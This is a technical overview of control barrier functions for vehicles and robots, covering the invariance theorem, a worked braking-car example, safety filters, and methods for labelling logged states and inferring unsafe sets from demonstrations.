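# Learning control barrier functions and safe sets from demonstrations and logged trajectories

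## What a control barrier function guarantees

A control barrier function, usually written h, is a scalar function of a machine's state used to prove that the machine can stay safe. Wherever h is zero or more, some control within the machine's limits keeps h at zero or more from then on. If h is negative at every collision (or whatever else the designer counts as failure), then a machine that starts with h ≥ 0 and chooses controls that keep h ≥ 0 never fails. Engineers have applied such functions to cruise control, lane keeping, walking robots, quadrotors and teams of mobile robots, mostly deriving h by hand or computing it from the equations of motion. Newer research fits h to recorded data, such as trajectories from a human expert or logs of a machine's ordinary operation, including crashes. A fitted h provides the safety guarantee only if it meets the exact conditions that make it a barrier.

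### The derivative condition

The theory mostly concerns control-affine systems, which have the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here x is the state (positions, speeds, angles) and u is the control, which must come from a set U of allowed values because a brake or a motor has a maximum force. The term f(x) gives the motion when the control is zero, and g(x) gives the effect of the control, which enters linearly. Vehicles and robots whose inputs are forces or torques mostly fit this description.

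The designer first defines the failure set, which contains the states that violate the safety specification, such as collisions. Everything outside it is the set S. The barrier defines a smaller region, the certified set C, which consists of all states with h(x) ≥ 0. C must lie inside S, which is usually easy to arrange, but it is harder to ensure that the machine can remain in C. A set is forward invariant under a controller if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it at all later times, and C is only useful if some allowed controller makes it forward invariant.

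Nobody can check that by going through all possible trajectories. The attraction of a barrier, as Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, explain, is that it replaces a condition on trajectories with a condition on single states. This is the derivative condition, which must hold at every x in C:

max over u in U of ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

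The expression being maximised is dh/dt, the rate at which h changes under the control u. The rate function α is increasing, with α(0) = 0; a common choice is α(h) = κh with κ > 0. At every certified state, some allowed control must therefore keep h from falling faster than α(h). Far inside C, where h is large, h can fall quickly. Near the boundary it can fall only slowly, and at the boundary it cannot fall at all.

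### The invariance theorem

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) presents the main theorem and its history. The theorem extends this check on single states to a guarantee about future trajectories. It assumes that f and g are locally Lipschitz (their rate of change is bounded near each state, so each starting state has exactly one trajectory), that h is continuously differentiable and satisfies the derivative condition on C, and that the gradient ∇h is nowhere zero on the boundary of C. Under these assumptions, any Lipschitz continuous controller whose control satisfies the inequality at every state of C makes C forward invariant.

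A trajectory can leave C only by taking h from positive to negative, so it must pass through h = 0. There α(h) = 0, so the inequality becomes dh/dt ≥ 0 and the motion cannot point outward. If α(h) = κh, the inequality dh/dt ≥ −κh implies h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−κt), so h may decay towards zero but cannot fall below it in finite time.

Without the assumption about the gradient, the boundary check can pass even when the system leaves C. For example, if a point on a line drifts left at unit speed, so dx/dt = −1, and h = x³, then C is the half-line x ≥ 0 and dh/dt = −3x², which is zero at x = 0. The boundary check passes because h is flat there, even though the point crosses the boundary. (The derivative condition even holds on all of C, with α(h) = 3h^(2/3).) This matters for fitted functions, whose gradient can vanish in places that nobody chose. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*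 (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) avoids the assumption by requiring the derivative condition on an open region somewhat larger than C, with a Lipschitz α, and by bounding h from below by the solution of dy/dt = −α(y). In the example, this stricter requirement correctly fails immediately to the left of zero.

The larger region also has a practical benefit. Outside C, h is negative, so −α(h) is positive and the condition forces h to rise. Ames and colleagues stress that a controller satisfying this condition drives the system back to C if noise or modelling error pushes it out. Not every barrier has this property, and the braking car below lacks it for a physical reason.

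Conversely, if C is closed and bounded, ∇h is nonzero on its boundary, and some controller keeps C forward invariant, then h satisfies the derivative condition on C for some choice of α. For such sets, the condition is therefore no stricter than forward invariance requires. The converse can fail when C is unbounded. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) gives an unbounded invariant set with dh/dt equal to 1 everywhere on its boundary, but no α works because dh/dt has no lower bound on any interior level set of h.

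This guarantee assumes that f and g are exact, that the controller reads the state without error, and that it acts continuously in time.

### A car and a wall

A car drives straight at a wall. Its state is the distance d to the wall and its speed v, its control u is the braking deceleration, and the brakes deliver at most a = 5 m/s². The equations are dd/dt = −v and dv/dt = −u, with u between 0 and 5, for as long as the car moves forward. Failure means d < 0. Consider

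h = d − v²/(2a).

The second term is the stopping distance under full braking, so h is the gap that would remain if the driver braked fully from now on. At v = 20 m/s the car needs 400/10 = 40 m to stop. If the wall is 100 m away, h = 60. At d = 40 m, h = 0 and the car would stop right at the wall. At d = 30 m the car has not crashed yet, but h = −10. Full braking over those 30 m only reduces v² from 400 to 100, so the car hits the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s.

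To check the derivative condition, differentiate:

dh/dt = −v + vu/a = −v(1 − u/a).

Full braking, u = a, gives dh/dt = 0. Since −α(h) is never positive on C, full braking satisfies the condition at every certified state, for any rate function α. The gradient of h is never zero because ∂h/∂d = 1. Also, h ≥ 0 implies d ≥ 0, so C lies inside S. Therefore h is a control barrier function for the car.

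The same formula shows what the rate function is for. Earlier versions of the theory required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, which would force a moving car to brake at full force even a kilometre from the wall, since any gentler braking lets h fall. With α(h) = κh and κ = 0.5 per second, the condition becomes v(1 − u/a) ≤ 0.5h. At 20 m/s, the car may coast when it is 100 m from the wall, but it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more at 60 m and at the full 5 m/s² at 40 m.

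At h = −10, full braking can only hold dh/dt at zero, so the car cannot return to C and will crash under any controller. A more cautious barrier would leave some margin. If the designer computes the stopping distance for brakes of 4 m/s², the certified set at 20 m/s starts at 50 m instead of 40 m, and real braking at 5 m/s² makes h rise at 5 m/s there. Both functions are valid barriers for the same car, but the second excludes some states from which the car could stop, such as d = 45 m.

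Ames and colleagues give the general method behind this example. They choose an evasive manoeuvre, here full braking, and define h(x) as the worst value that the safety measure, here the distance, takes during the manoeuvre, starting from state x. Under mild smoothness conditions, h is a barrier. The lane-keeping barrier in their 2016 paper applies much the same idea to lateral motion. It equals the distance to the edge of the lane in the direction of drift, minus the lateral speed squared over twice the maximum lateral acceleration. They allow up to 0.9 m of displacement and 0.3 g of lateral acceleration.

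### Not failed yet

The car at 30 m is in an unrecoverable state, meaning that it has not failed yet but no allowed control can prevent failure. Such states make the subject difficult. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats them as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control, since an action that violates no constraint now can still make a later failure unavoidable.

A classifier that separates failed from unfailed states is therefore not a barrier. A perfect one for the car would be positive for d > 0 and negative for d < 0, just like the function h = d. The derivative of h is −v, which does not contain u. If the car is still moving when it reaches the wall, h falls through zero whatever the driver does, and the derivative condition fails where it is needed. More data would not help, because the classifier already makes no errors. Robey and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier method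 that trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to separate safe from unsafe regions, because nothing in the training ensures that a control exists that can keep the system inside the region marked safe.

A standard fix for a distance function h with this defect is to also require h₁ = dh/dt + γh ≥ 0 for some positive γ. The control then appears in the derivative of h₁, but the condition ignores how strong the control is. For the car, γ = 2 gives h₁ = 2d − v, which certifies every distance above 10 m as safe at 20 m/s, including the 30 m from which the car crashes. Staying inside the set at the 10 m boundary would take 40 m/s² of braking, eight times what the brakes can deliver. Wang and colleagues found the same fault in a less contrived example. They used a five-state model of a small vehicle on a race track, with an acceleration limit of 1 m/s². They built a barrier from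 the distance to the track edge with γ = 2 and compared the resulting set with the largest safe set, which they had computed numerically. The distance-based set contained many states outside the largest safe set, which they attributed to the missing input limits.

### From a barrier to a controller

A barrier is applied through a safety filter, a program that takes the control proposed by a nominal controller and changes it as little as possible so that the derivative condition holds. The nominal controller is built for the task and has no guarantee of its own. In the example with κ = 0.5, suppose a cruise controller commands zero acceleration at 20 m/s. The filter leaves that command unchanged at 100 m from the wall, but at 60 m it replaces it with 2.5 m/s² of braking. For control-affine systems the condition is linear in u, so the filter can compute the correction by solving a small optimisation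 problem at every control step.

### Where barriers came from

The mathematics behind control barrier functions dates back to 1942, when Mitio Nagumo proved, for systems without inputs, that a set is invariant exactly when the motion at its boundary never points outward. In the 2000s Stephen Prajna, with Ali Jadbabaie and other colleagues, introduced barrier certificates, functions that separate a system's starting states from its unsafe states and so prove safety without simulating any trajectory. They took the word "barrier" from optimisation, where it means a term added to the objective to keep the solution out of undesirable regions. Their certificates verified systems with no control left to choose. In 2007 Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer extended the idea to systems with a control to choose and gave the first definition of a control barrier function, which in effect required that some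 control make dh/dt ≥ 0.

As the car example shows, that is stricter than safety requires. Ames and colleagues relaxed it to the present condition with −α(h), first in a 2014 conference paper and then in a longer 2016 paper. Their first version used functions that grow to infinity at the boundary of the safe set. The version in which h goes to zero at the boundary is now the usual one, because h stays defined outside C and an onboard computer doesn't have to handle unbounded values.

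### Why people learn them, and from what

Once h is known, writing down a controller is fairly routine, but finding h is hard, and Wang and colleagues note that no universal formula exists. Someone who understands the system well enough can design h by hand, but the effort grows quickly. For a car following another on a straight road, with limits on both cars' brakes, the exact barrier in the 2016 paper already needs separate formulas depending on which car has the stronger brakes and how their speeds compare, even though the system has only three state variables. Simulating the evasive manoeuvre can replace the algebra, but the filter also needs the gradient of h, and Ames and colleagues warn that approximating it numerically becomes hard as the number of state variables grows.

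Numerical methods that lay a grid over the state space closely approximate the largest safe set without any such insight, but the grid grows quickly with the number of state variables. For the five-variable race-track vehicle, Wang and colleagues used 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, about 159 million. A sixth variable with 50 grid points would raise that to roughly 8 billion. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit on standard hardware at about six variables, unless the system has some special structure, and the usual quadrotor model has twelve. Methods that search for a polynomial h avoid the grid but also scale poorly with the state dimension and the polynomial's degree.

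Fitting h to data is an attempt to do without both the insight and the grid, and what it can achieve depends a lot on the data. The cleanest data are safe expert demonstrations, which are states and controls recorded from a competent driver or pilot who never fails. Robey and colleagues use such demonstrations. In one of their experiments, on collision avoidance between two drones, the experts were people playing through a video-game interface. Demonstrations show controls that worked, but they contain no failures and give little information about how close to failure the expert could safely have gone.

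Mixed logs come from machines that sometimes crash. A crash shows which states belong to the failure set, but not when the crash became unavoidable. A log of the car would show the impact at d = 0 but would not mark d = 40 m, the last point at which the car could have stopped from 20 m/s. Other logs contain only unlabeled states and controls from ordinary operation, and someone has to decide afterwards which of them were safe. None of these recordings contains the sign of h.

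## Labelling logged states as safe or unsafe

Fitting a barrier function h to a log requires labeled training states. Training pushes h above zero at positive states and below zero at negative ones. The correct label depends on whether some allowed control could still have prevented failure, but a log contains only the controls that were chosen. A single run that passes through a state and stays safe afterward proves that state recoverable, as long as the same controls would have the same effect again. Recorded crashes cannot prove a state unrecoverable, however many there are, because the proof must rule out every allowed control.

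The two kinds of labelling error also have different consequences. If an unrecoverable state is labelled safe, the safety filter may let the machine drive into it, whereas labelling a recoverable state unsafe usually just makes C smaller than it could be. Most labelling rules therefore exclude many recoverable states from C to keep unrecoverable ones out.

### Positives from runs that did not fail

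States on safe demonstrations are usually labelled safe. The braking car example shows two ways this rule can fail if applied carelessly.

Suppose a logger records the car's state ten times a second. The car approaches the wall at 20 m/s, and the driver brakes fully, but only from 30 m away. The car takes 2.5 seconds to go from the 40 m mark to the wall, and the logger records 24 states in between. None of them violates the safety specification, so a rule that labels every non-violating state as safe would label all 24 as safe, even though h is between −2 and −10 at each one.

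Now suppose the driver coasts at 20 m/s and the logger stops at 32 m. The last four logged states, at 38, 36, 34 and 32 m, are unrecoverable, but the log looks like a safe demonstration because the crash happens after the recording ends.

In *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025) close the second gap by counting a run as successful only if its last state lies in a target set where the machine can remain indefinitely. Every state on such a run is recoverable, because the rest of the run leads from that state to the target set. For the braking car, a run would have to end at a standstill in front of the wall. When a log has no such ending, one can discard its tail instead. An unrecoverable car travelling at 20 m/s or less hits the wall within four seconds, since full braking would stop it in that time. Any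 state followed by four crash-free seconds was therefore recoverable. This method requires a known upper limit on how long a machine can be unrecoverable before it fails, which is easy to work out for the car but rarely for more complicated machines.

Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, simulate emergency manoeuvres from each state instead of relying on what the driver did. They use a surrogate model (a dynamics model fitted to recorded trajectories) and the actuator limits, and label a state safe only if at least one manoeuvre avoids failure. They argue that labels based on obstacle shape miss the unrecoverable states entirely, and that the correction grows with speed, as expected when stopping distance is proportional to v². The unrecoverable states lie between the failure set and the true safety boundary, where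 the filter needs the barrier function to have the correct sign. The manoeuvre test wrongly rejects a recoverable state if the manoeuvre that would save it is not on the list, and a poor surrogate model can cause errors in both directions.

### Relabelling the steps before a crash

A simpler correction, which needs no model, is to relabel a fixed number of states before each recorded failure as negatives. This removes some of the false positives, but no single number is right for all runs. If the driver never brakes, the crash comes 2 seconds after the car passes 40 m. If the driver brakes fully from 39 m, it comes about 3.4 seconds after. A 2-second window fits the first run but leaves 1.4 seconds of unrecoverable states among the positives in the second. A 5-second window covers both, but in the run without braking it reaches back to 100 m, where braking at a gentle 2 m/s² would have prevented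 the crash.

A state is recoverable if some allowed control could still have prevented the crash, but the labelling window before a crash only reflects how long the logged controller took to crash. A bad controller's log contains many states from which a better controller would have recovered, and a long window labels all of them unsafe.

With a simulator, one can test whether a better controller avoids failure from those states. *SAC-Loco* (2025), a control method for four-legged robots, does this with the 150 steps before each failure. It trains a recovery policy that starts from these states, then restarts the robot in each one and labels the state by whether the policy recovers. An unsafe label then means that this policy could not recover, which is stronger evidence than the original crash but does not prove that the state is unsafe.

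Cao and colleagues use only logged data and initially treat the states on failed runs as undecided. For each undecided state, they find the states from successful runs within a radius ρ. If the undecided state lies in the convex hull of those neighbours (the smallest convex region containing them), they remove it from the negatives. This is exact wherever the set of recoverable states is locally convex. For the braking car, that is everywhere, because the states with d ≥ v²/(2a) form a convex region. If successful drivers have passed on all sides of the state 60 m and 20 m/s, the method removes that state from the negatives, even if many other drivers crashed after reaching it. Where the set is not convex, the method can also remove states that lie up to ρ outside it, so a large radius can mislabel unrecoverable states near inward corners. A small radius includes too few neighbours, which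 leaves recoverable states among the negatives.

### Negatives from the failure set

When the failure set has a formula, such as d < 0 or two aircraft closer than a minimum distance, an engineer can sample as many negatives from it as needed without causing real crashes. These labels are always correct, but they cover none of the unrecoverable states outside the failure set. For the car at 20 m/s, they provide no negatives between 0 and 40 m. The derivative condition then has to push the boundary of C out to 40 m during training, and any false positives in that stretch make this harder.

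This also requires that someone be able to write down the failure set. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) lists this requirement as a limitation of existing methods, and *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) infers the constraint from demonstrations instead.

### Negatives from a shell around the data

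Robey and colleagues get their negatives without any examples of failure. They place a ball of radius ε around every demonstrated state and call the union of these balls D. To keep D inside S, they shrink ε or drop demonstrated states that lie too close to the failure set. They then add a thin shell of width σ around D, sample points from it on a grid or at random, and use those points as negatives. These points don't need recorded controls because the fit imposes the derivative condition only at demonstrated states. Their proof of safety relies on the fact that C cannot extend beyond D if h is negative throughout the shell.

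The shell conflicts with the outermost positives because h must fall from γ_s at a positive to −γ_u at a negative. If L_h is the steepest slope allowed, the two states must be at least (γ_s + γ_u)/L_h apart. Only demonstrated states at least that far from every negative therefore serve as positives. Demonstrated states closer than that have no sign label, but their recorded controls still enter the derivative condition.

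In a two-dimensional test problem, failure means that either coordinate exceeds 1. The expert circles the origin at radii of about 0.27, 0.30 and 0.33, and other demonstrations return to these circles from inside and outside. States on the circles are the positives, and states at radii of 0.1 and 0.5 are the negatives. With γ_s = 0.1 and γ_u = 0.3, h must fall by 0.4 between the positives and the nearest negatives, a distance of about 0.17. The learned C is a ring with radii of roughly 0.23 and 0.40. It leaves out nearly all of S, which is an infinite quarter of the plane. The negatives at radius 0.1 are at least 0.9 away from any failure.

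The method therefore assumes that the demonstrations cover every state the machine will need. Drivers who brake at 2.5 m/s² begin at 80 m when travelling at 20 m/s. With only their logs, the shell starts a little closer than 80 m, and the learned barrier excludes 70 m even though 40 m is enough. Vamsi and colleagues describe the labels in earlier work, including this method, as geometric, meaning that the learned set just traces the obstacles. That is not right for the shell, because its shape comes from the data and depends on the obstacles only through the requirement that D lie inside S.

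The shell also helps reveal the problem with the log that stops early. If the recording ends with the car coasting at 32 m, the shell puts negatives just beyond the end, and the recorded control carries the car into them. No h can be positive earlier in that run, satisfy the derivative condition with the recorded controls throughout D, and be negative in the shell. The exact fitting problem therefore has no solution, so the engineer at least learns that something is wrong with the data. A neural network trained with penalties would still return a function, but it would violate the constraints near the end of the log.

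Robey and colleagues show that negatives in the hole of a ring, where states are safe, can often be dropped. A trajectory that starts in the hole has to cross the ring before it can reach a failure, and once it is in C the filter can keep it there. The same holds for any region in S from which every continuous path to a failure passes through C. In their example, two aircraft must stay at least 0.5 units apart, and the negatives are states with a separation of up to 0.55. A full shell would also require negatives at the outer edge of the data, but Robey and colleagues instead sample safe states there, with separations between 1.5 and 2.5, because aircraft that far apart have to come closer before they can collide. The filters built on the learned barriers kept the aircraft apart from every starting position tested, though a barrier derived by hand let them pass closer together. The argument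 for dropping negatives depends on continuous motion. If a controller acts only at intervals, the state could cross a very thin C between two updates.

### Negatives picked out of the safe data

Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, point out that the shell is generally hard to sample, because it has no simple shape and no quick test can tell whether a point lies in it. They instead take their negatives from the edge of the demonstrated states. For each state, they count how many other states have it among their k nearest neighbours. States at the edge of the data tend to get low counts because they have neighbours on one side only. Every state with a count at or below a threshold η is relabelled from positive to negative.

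For example, with five evenly spaced points on a line and k = 2, the middle point is among the two nearest neighbors of all four other points. The points next to it are each among the two nearest neighbors of two others, and the end points are each among those of only one. A threshold of η = 1 therefore selects only the two end points.

Lindemann and colleagues tested this on lane keeping in the driving simulator CARLA. The state had four components: the car's speed, an internal variable of the speed controller, the distance from the reference path and the heading error. They used k = 200 and set η so that 40% of the demonstrated states became negatives, although the expert controller had passed safely through all of them. In four dimensions, the layer containing 40% of the points can be thin. If the data filled a box evenly, the outermost 6% on each side would contain that many. With full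 knowledge of the state, one run under the learned barrier ended in a collision, on a course that was not in the training data.

The count also depends on how sparse the data are. An isolated state in the middle of the data, such as a swerve the expert made only once, may be labelled as a negative even though it may be the log's most informative example of how to get out of danger. Instead of using these geometric rules, some methods take as negatives the states that follow actions an expert would not take.

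### A few labels and many unlabelled states

Relabelling fixes in advance how many states before a crash are labelled unsafe. *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (Yu, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) instead leaves the nine steps before each collision unlabelled, which is 1.8 seconds in its simulations, and classifies them while training the barrier. It labels states on collision-free runs as safe and collision states as unsafe.

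By the definition of a barrier, one of these states is recoverable if some control leads from it to a next state with h > 0. This test is reliable only if h is accurate at the next state, and early in training h is often wrong, especially where data is sparse. Yu and colleagues therefore also require the next state to resemble the training data. They label the state unsafe if no control meets both conditions.

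In the car example, with steps of 0.2 seconds, full braking from 44 m and 20 m/s leads to 40.1 m and 19 m/s. If other drivers passed near that state and stopped in time, the rule labels 44 m safe, even though the driver in this log crashed. Full braking from 30 m at the same speed leads to 26.1 m and 19 m/s, where no successful driver has been, so the rule labels 30 m unsafe. Both labels are correct, and no fixed window was necessary. But if no driver who stopped in time came closer than 60 m at that speed, the rule also labels 44 m unsafe, because it cannot distinguish dangerous states from states that successful drivers never visited.

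To carry out the rule, Yu and colleagues train two more networks alongside the barrier, a rejection model and an actor. The rejection model consists of two classifiers that share all layers except the last and use different thresholds, c = 0.1 and 1 − c = 0.9. A state passes only if both scores exceed their thresholds. This tests how confident the classifiers are that a state is safe, not how close it is to the data, so a state far from the data can pass if both score it highly. The actor is trained to propose the control that raises h the most while leading to a state that passes. If this control fails the test, the rule labels the current state unsafe without trying any others, so a badly trained actor causes safe states to be labelled unsafe. The rule also needs the robot's dynamics to compute the next state.

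Labelling begins after the first tenth of training, when h is partly trained, and each new batch of unlabelled states is labelled afresh, so an early error need not be permanent. But until the error is corrected, one state wrongly labelled safe can make the states leading to it look safe too.

Yu and colleagues impose the derivative condition in the loss with the actor's control, whereas earlier methods used the recorded control. The definition of a barrier only requires that some control satisfies the inequality, so requiring every recorded control to satisfy it is too strict if a log mixes careful and reckless drivers. Yu and colleagues also divide h by its average over a fixed sample of safe states, because otherwise training sometimes shrinks h towards zero everywhere without meeting the conditions.

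The simulations used static obstacles and three vehicle models with five state variables, and each test ran 100 random scenarios. The baseline was a standard neural barrier trained on recorded controls, with the last steps before each crash relabelled as unsafe. The baseline did worse when the data came from controllers with varied settings, while the new method handled the mixture. Without the rejection model, learning was noticeably slower, and in the simplest vehicle model the barrier overfitted to its few labels. Even a small number of unlabelled states helped. Yu and colleagues think this is because the labelled safe runs come from cautious driving, while the unlabelled ones reach the safety boundary.

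For the hardware test, they drove a wheeled robot by hand around pedestrians for 40 minutes, with about 15 minutes of successful driving and 25 minutes of driving that deliberately ended in failure. The robot's speed limit was 0.22 m/s, and the state had eleven variables, including each pedestrian's recent positions. Over 30 runs, the new method succeeded in 93.3% and the baseline barrier in 46.7%. A potential-field controller, which steers as if obstacles repelled the robot, and one standard navigation package each succeeded in 80.0%, and a second package in 86.7%. On successful runs, the new method passed closest to pedestrians. Its minimum distance was 0.578 m, compared with 0.610 m for the baseline and 0.668 to 0.697 m for the other three.

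The new method succeeded in 28 runs and the baseline in 14, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. It beat the best navigation package by only two runs, which is too few to call it safer. The hardware test does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the new method also changes which controls enter the derivative condition and how the training scales h. Yu and colleagues attribute the baseline's result to both the mixed manual driving and the wasted pre-crash states. Their own method failed only when pedestrians moved in ways that were not in the training data, and they do not claim that it completely guarantees safety.

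The table lists the label sources with what each one assumes and the error it typically makes.

| Label source | Assumption | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Positives: every state that has not failed | No recorded state is unrecoverable | States just before a crash, or before an early end of the log, become positives |
| Positives: runs that end where the machine can stay (Cao and colleagues) | The same controls would work again | Recoverable states that nobody visited get no label |
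| Both: simulated emergency manoeuvres (Vamsi and colleagues) | The model is accurate and the list of manoeuvres is good | Recoverable states become negatives if the right manoeuvre is missing; model errors go both ways |
| Negatives: the known failure set | Someone can write the failure set down | Unrecoverable states outside it get no negative label |
| Negatives: a fixed number of steps before a crash | Every crash becomes unavoidable equally early | A short window leaves false positives; a long one rejects states that a better controller would have saved |
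| Both: restarts with a recovery policy (*SAC-Loco*) | A simulator can restart in any state, and the policy recovers whenever recovery is possible | Recoverable states become negatives if the policy is weak |
| Negatives: failed runs minus states surrounded by safe ones (Cao and colleagues) | The recoverable set is locally convex | Unrecoverable states near inward corners escape the negatives; recoverable states without safe neighbours stay in |
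| Negatives: a shell around the data (Robey and colleagues) | The demonstrations cover every state the machine needs | Recoverable states just outside the data become negatives |
| Negatives: boundary points of the data (Lindemann and colleagues) | Few reverse neighbours means the edge of the data | Safe demonstrated states become negatives, including rare ones in the interior |
| Both: the barrier's own verdict on the next state (Yu and colleagues) | The dynamics are known, and h is right about familiar states | Unfamiliar recoverable states become negatives; a wrong positive can spread to earlier states |

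## Inferring the unsafe states from demonstrations alone

Tailgating has no agreed formula, because how close is too close depends on the speed, the road surface and what the driver ahead may do. An engineer therefore cannot sample negatives from a known failure set, and logs of careful drivers contain no examples of tailgating. Rules that take negatives from the edge of the data still apply, but they don't distinguish between gaps that drivers avoid as dangerous and gaps they never had a reason to use.

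Inverse constraint learning tries to separate these cases by also considering the task. If a driver in a hurry still stays 50 m behind a truck, driving closer is probably unsafe. Glen Chou, Dmitry Berenson and Necmiye Ozay used this reasoning in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018). They sample trajectories that would have completed the same task at a lower cost, within the known dynamics and control limits. Each of these must violate the unknown constraint somewhere, or a good expert would have chosen it. An integer program then searches for a set of unsafe states consistent with both the sampled trajectories and the safe demonstrations.

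### Learning from what the expert passed up

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, point out that such trajectories are hard to sample in high-dimensional problems, and they find them by reinforcement learning instead. Their method maintains a constraint function c(x), where a high value means that x is forbidden. The simplest start is c = 0 everywhere, which forbids nothing. The method then repeats three steps:

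1. Train a policy π to earn as much task reward r as possible under the current constraint: maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c). Here π_E is the expert and J(π, f) is the expected sum of f along the trajectories of π.
2. Compare the states that the policy visits with the states in the demonstrations.
3. Choose a new c that is high where the policies trained so far have gone and low where the expert went, by maximising the average of J(π_i, c) − J(π_E, c) over those policies, minus a regularisation term.

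In the tailgating case, the first policy gets a reward for arriving early and might close the gap to 5 m. The experts never followed that closely, so c rises at that distance. The next policy leaves a somewhat larger gap that c does not yet forbid, and c rises there too. This continues until the policy can gain no more time without following at a forbidden distance.

Kim and colleagues prove that at least one of the constraints found over the rounds yields a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint only slightly more. The excess shrinks towards zero with more rounds, provided the true constraint is among the candidates. The guarantee covers only the policy for this task, so c itself can still be wrong. If two constraints differ only at states the expert never visits, the demonstrations can't be used to tell which is correct. That may not matter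 for imitation, but a barrier needs the correct sign at more states, because a safety filter may have to correct a nominal controller that reaches states the trained policy never would.

### Dangerous or just out of the way

Suppose a warehouse robot carries boxes from a door to a shelf. The trip is 10 m through aisle A and 14 m through aisle B, and the expert always takes A. The expert may be avoiding a hole in B's floor or just taking the shorter route. A policy that strictly maximises reward also takes A, so comparing it with the expert gives no evidence about whether B is safe. But reinforcement learning commonly adds an entropy bonus, a reward for acting randomly, and a policy with this bonus sometimes enters B. Since the expert never does, the third step forbids B. Kim and colleagues identify this as the typical failure of learning from a single task, where the constraint forbids everything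 the expert did not do.

The evidence would be much stronger if the expert had taken B even though A was shorter. A would then have to pass through an unsafe state, assuming the expert takes the shortest safe path.

Kim and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations of several tasks that have the same dynamics and constraint. In the warehouse, a second task could end at a shelf for which B is the shorter route. If the expert uses B, the demonstrations show that B is safe. If the expert detours through A, they are evidence that B is unsafe. The algorithm learns one policy per task but only one constraint for all of them.

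One experiment tested this with a simulated legged robot in a maze, where it could walk through the walls with a penalty for each step. In each of the ten tasks, it had to go from the left side to a different cell in the rightmost column. With data from one task, the learned constraint contained walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and taking their average or maximum also failed, probably because each constraint ruled out the routes of the other tasks. A single constraint trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze.

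Exact recovery takes far more data. Kim and colleagues show that the demonstrations determine the constraint uniquely if there are as many distinct optimal experts as state-action pairs, each giving up some reward to stay safe. For a 10 × 10 grid with four moves, that means 400 experts. They consider this too strong a goal and prove a weaker result for tasks drawn at random from some distribution. After enough tasks, policies trained under the learned constraint are, on average, nearly as safe as the expert on new tasks from that distribution. The number of tasks required grows with the square of the task length but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. The constraint can still be badly wrong on a few tasks, or in states that no task in the distribution would lead a machine to but a disturbance could.

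Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, respond differently to overcautious constraints. They score each state and action using both the expected task reward and an estimate of the state's safety, so their policy can still take a rewarding step that may be unsafe. This is reasonable for imitation but less suitable for a barrier, which has to rule out such steps.

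### Why the inferred set suits a barrier

In the braking example, suppose many careful drivers approach the wall at all possible speeds. None of them is ever 30 m away at 20 m/s, a state from which the car can no longer avoid the wall. A policy trained only to arrive early does pass through that state, so inverse constraint learning forbids it, even though the car has not yet hit the wall.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that no number of safe demonstrations can distinguish the failure set from its backward reachable tube, the larger set that also contains every state from which failure is unavoidable. An expert who never fails can never enter one of those states, so avoiding either set leads to exactly the same optimal behaviour.

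The second half of the argument shows that learning returns the larger set. Let ρ_π(x) and ρ_E(x) be how often the unconstrained policy and the expert visit x. The ideal classifier between their states is

c(x) = log(ρ_π(x)/ρ_E(x)).

The entropy bonus makes ρ_π positive everywhere. ρ_E is zero at failed and unrecoverable states, so c is infinite there. If the expert visits every recoverable state, c is finite at all of them, and the states with infinite c are exactly the backward reachable tube.

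This is useful for learning a barrier. The states outside the tube form the largest set in which the machine can stay safe, so no valid C can be larger. The inferred constraint supplies negative examples that sampling from a known failure set misses.

However, the result depends heavily on coverage. The formula makes c infinite at every state the expert never visited, so the unused aisle is again misclassified as unsafe. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that a single expert will rarely cover all recoverable states, and they rely on multiple tasks to fill the gaps. Their definition of the tube also assumes the worst possible disturbance, such as the strongest gust of wind. An expert who met only mild wind may have passed safely through a state from which a strong gust would cause a crash, and the classifier would then count that state as safe.

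Qadri and colleagues tested the claim on two simulated cars that had to steer around a circular obstacle while a disturbance pushed them. The agile car could reverse at up to 0.9 units per second, faster than the disturbance could push it, but the other could reverse at only 0.1. They trained on demonstrations of about 200 tasks per car and computed the true tubes on a grid of 8 million points. The inferred constraints resembled the true tubes, and the less agile car had the larger tube. The agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle. They think this explains why earlier work, which mostly used agile systems, seemed to recover the failure set itself. They attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the demonstrations, since each additional task requires training another policy.

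### One machine's constraint on another

Which states are unrecoverable depends on what the machine can do, so the inferred constraint does too. At 20 m/s the car's boundary is at 40 m, but a truck that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 80 m. A barrier trained on the car's labels would certify the truck as safe at 60 m, where it can no longer stop in time. Labels from truck drivers would keep the car safe but needlessly exclude distances between 40 and 80 m.

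Qadri and colleagues analyse the transfer for policies rather than barriers. A truck policy trained under the car's constraint with the truck's own dynamics can still learn to avoid states that lead into the forbidden set. Labels alone do not provide this lookahead. The engineer would find the error by checking the derivative condition with the truck's equations, because at the car's boundary the truck's brakes cannot stop h from falling.

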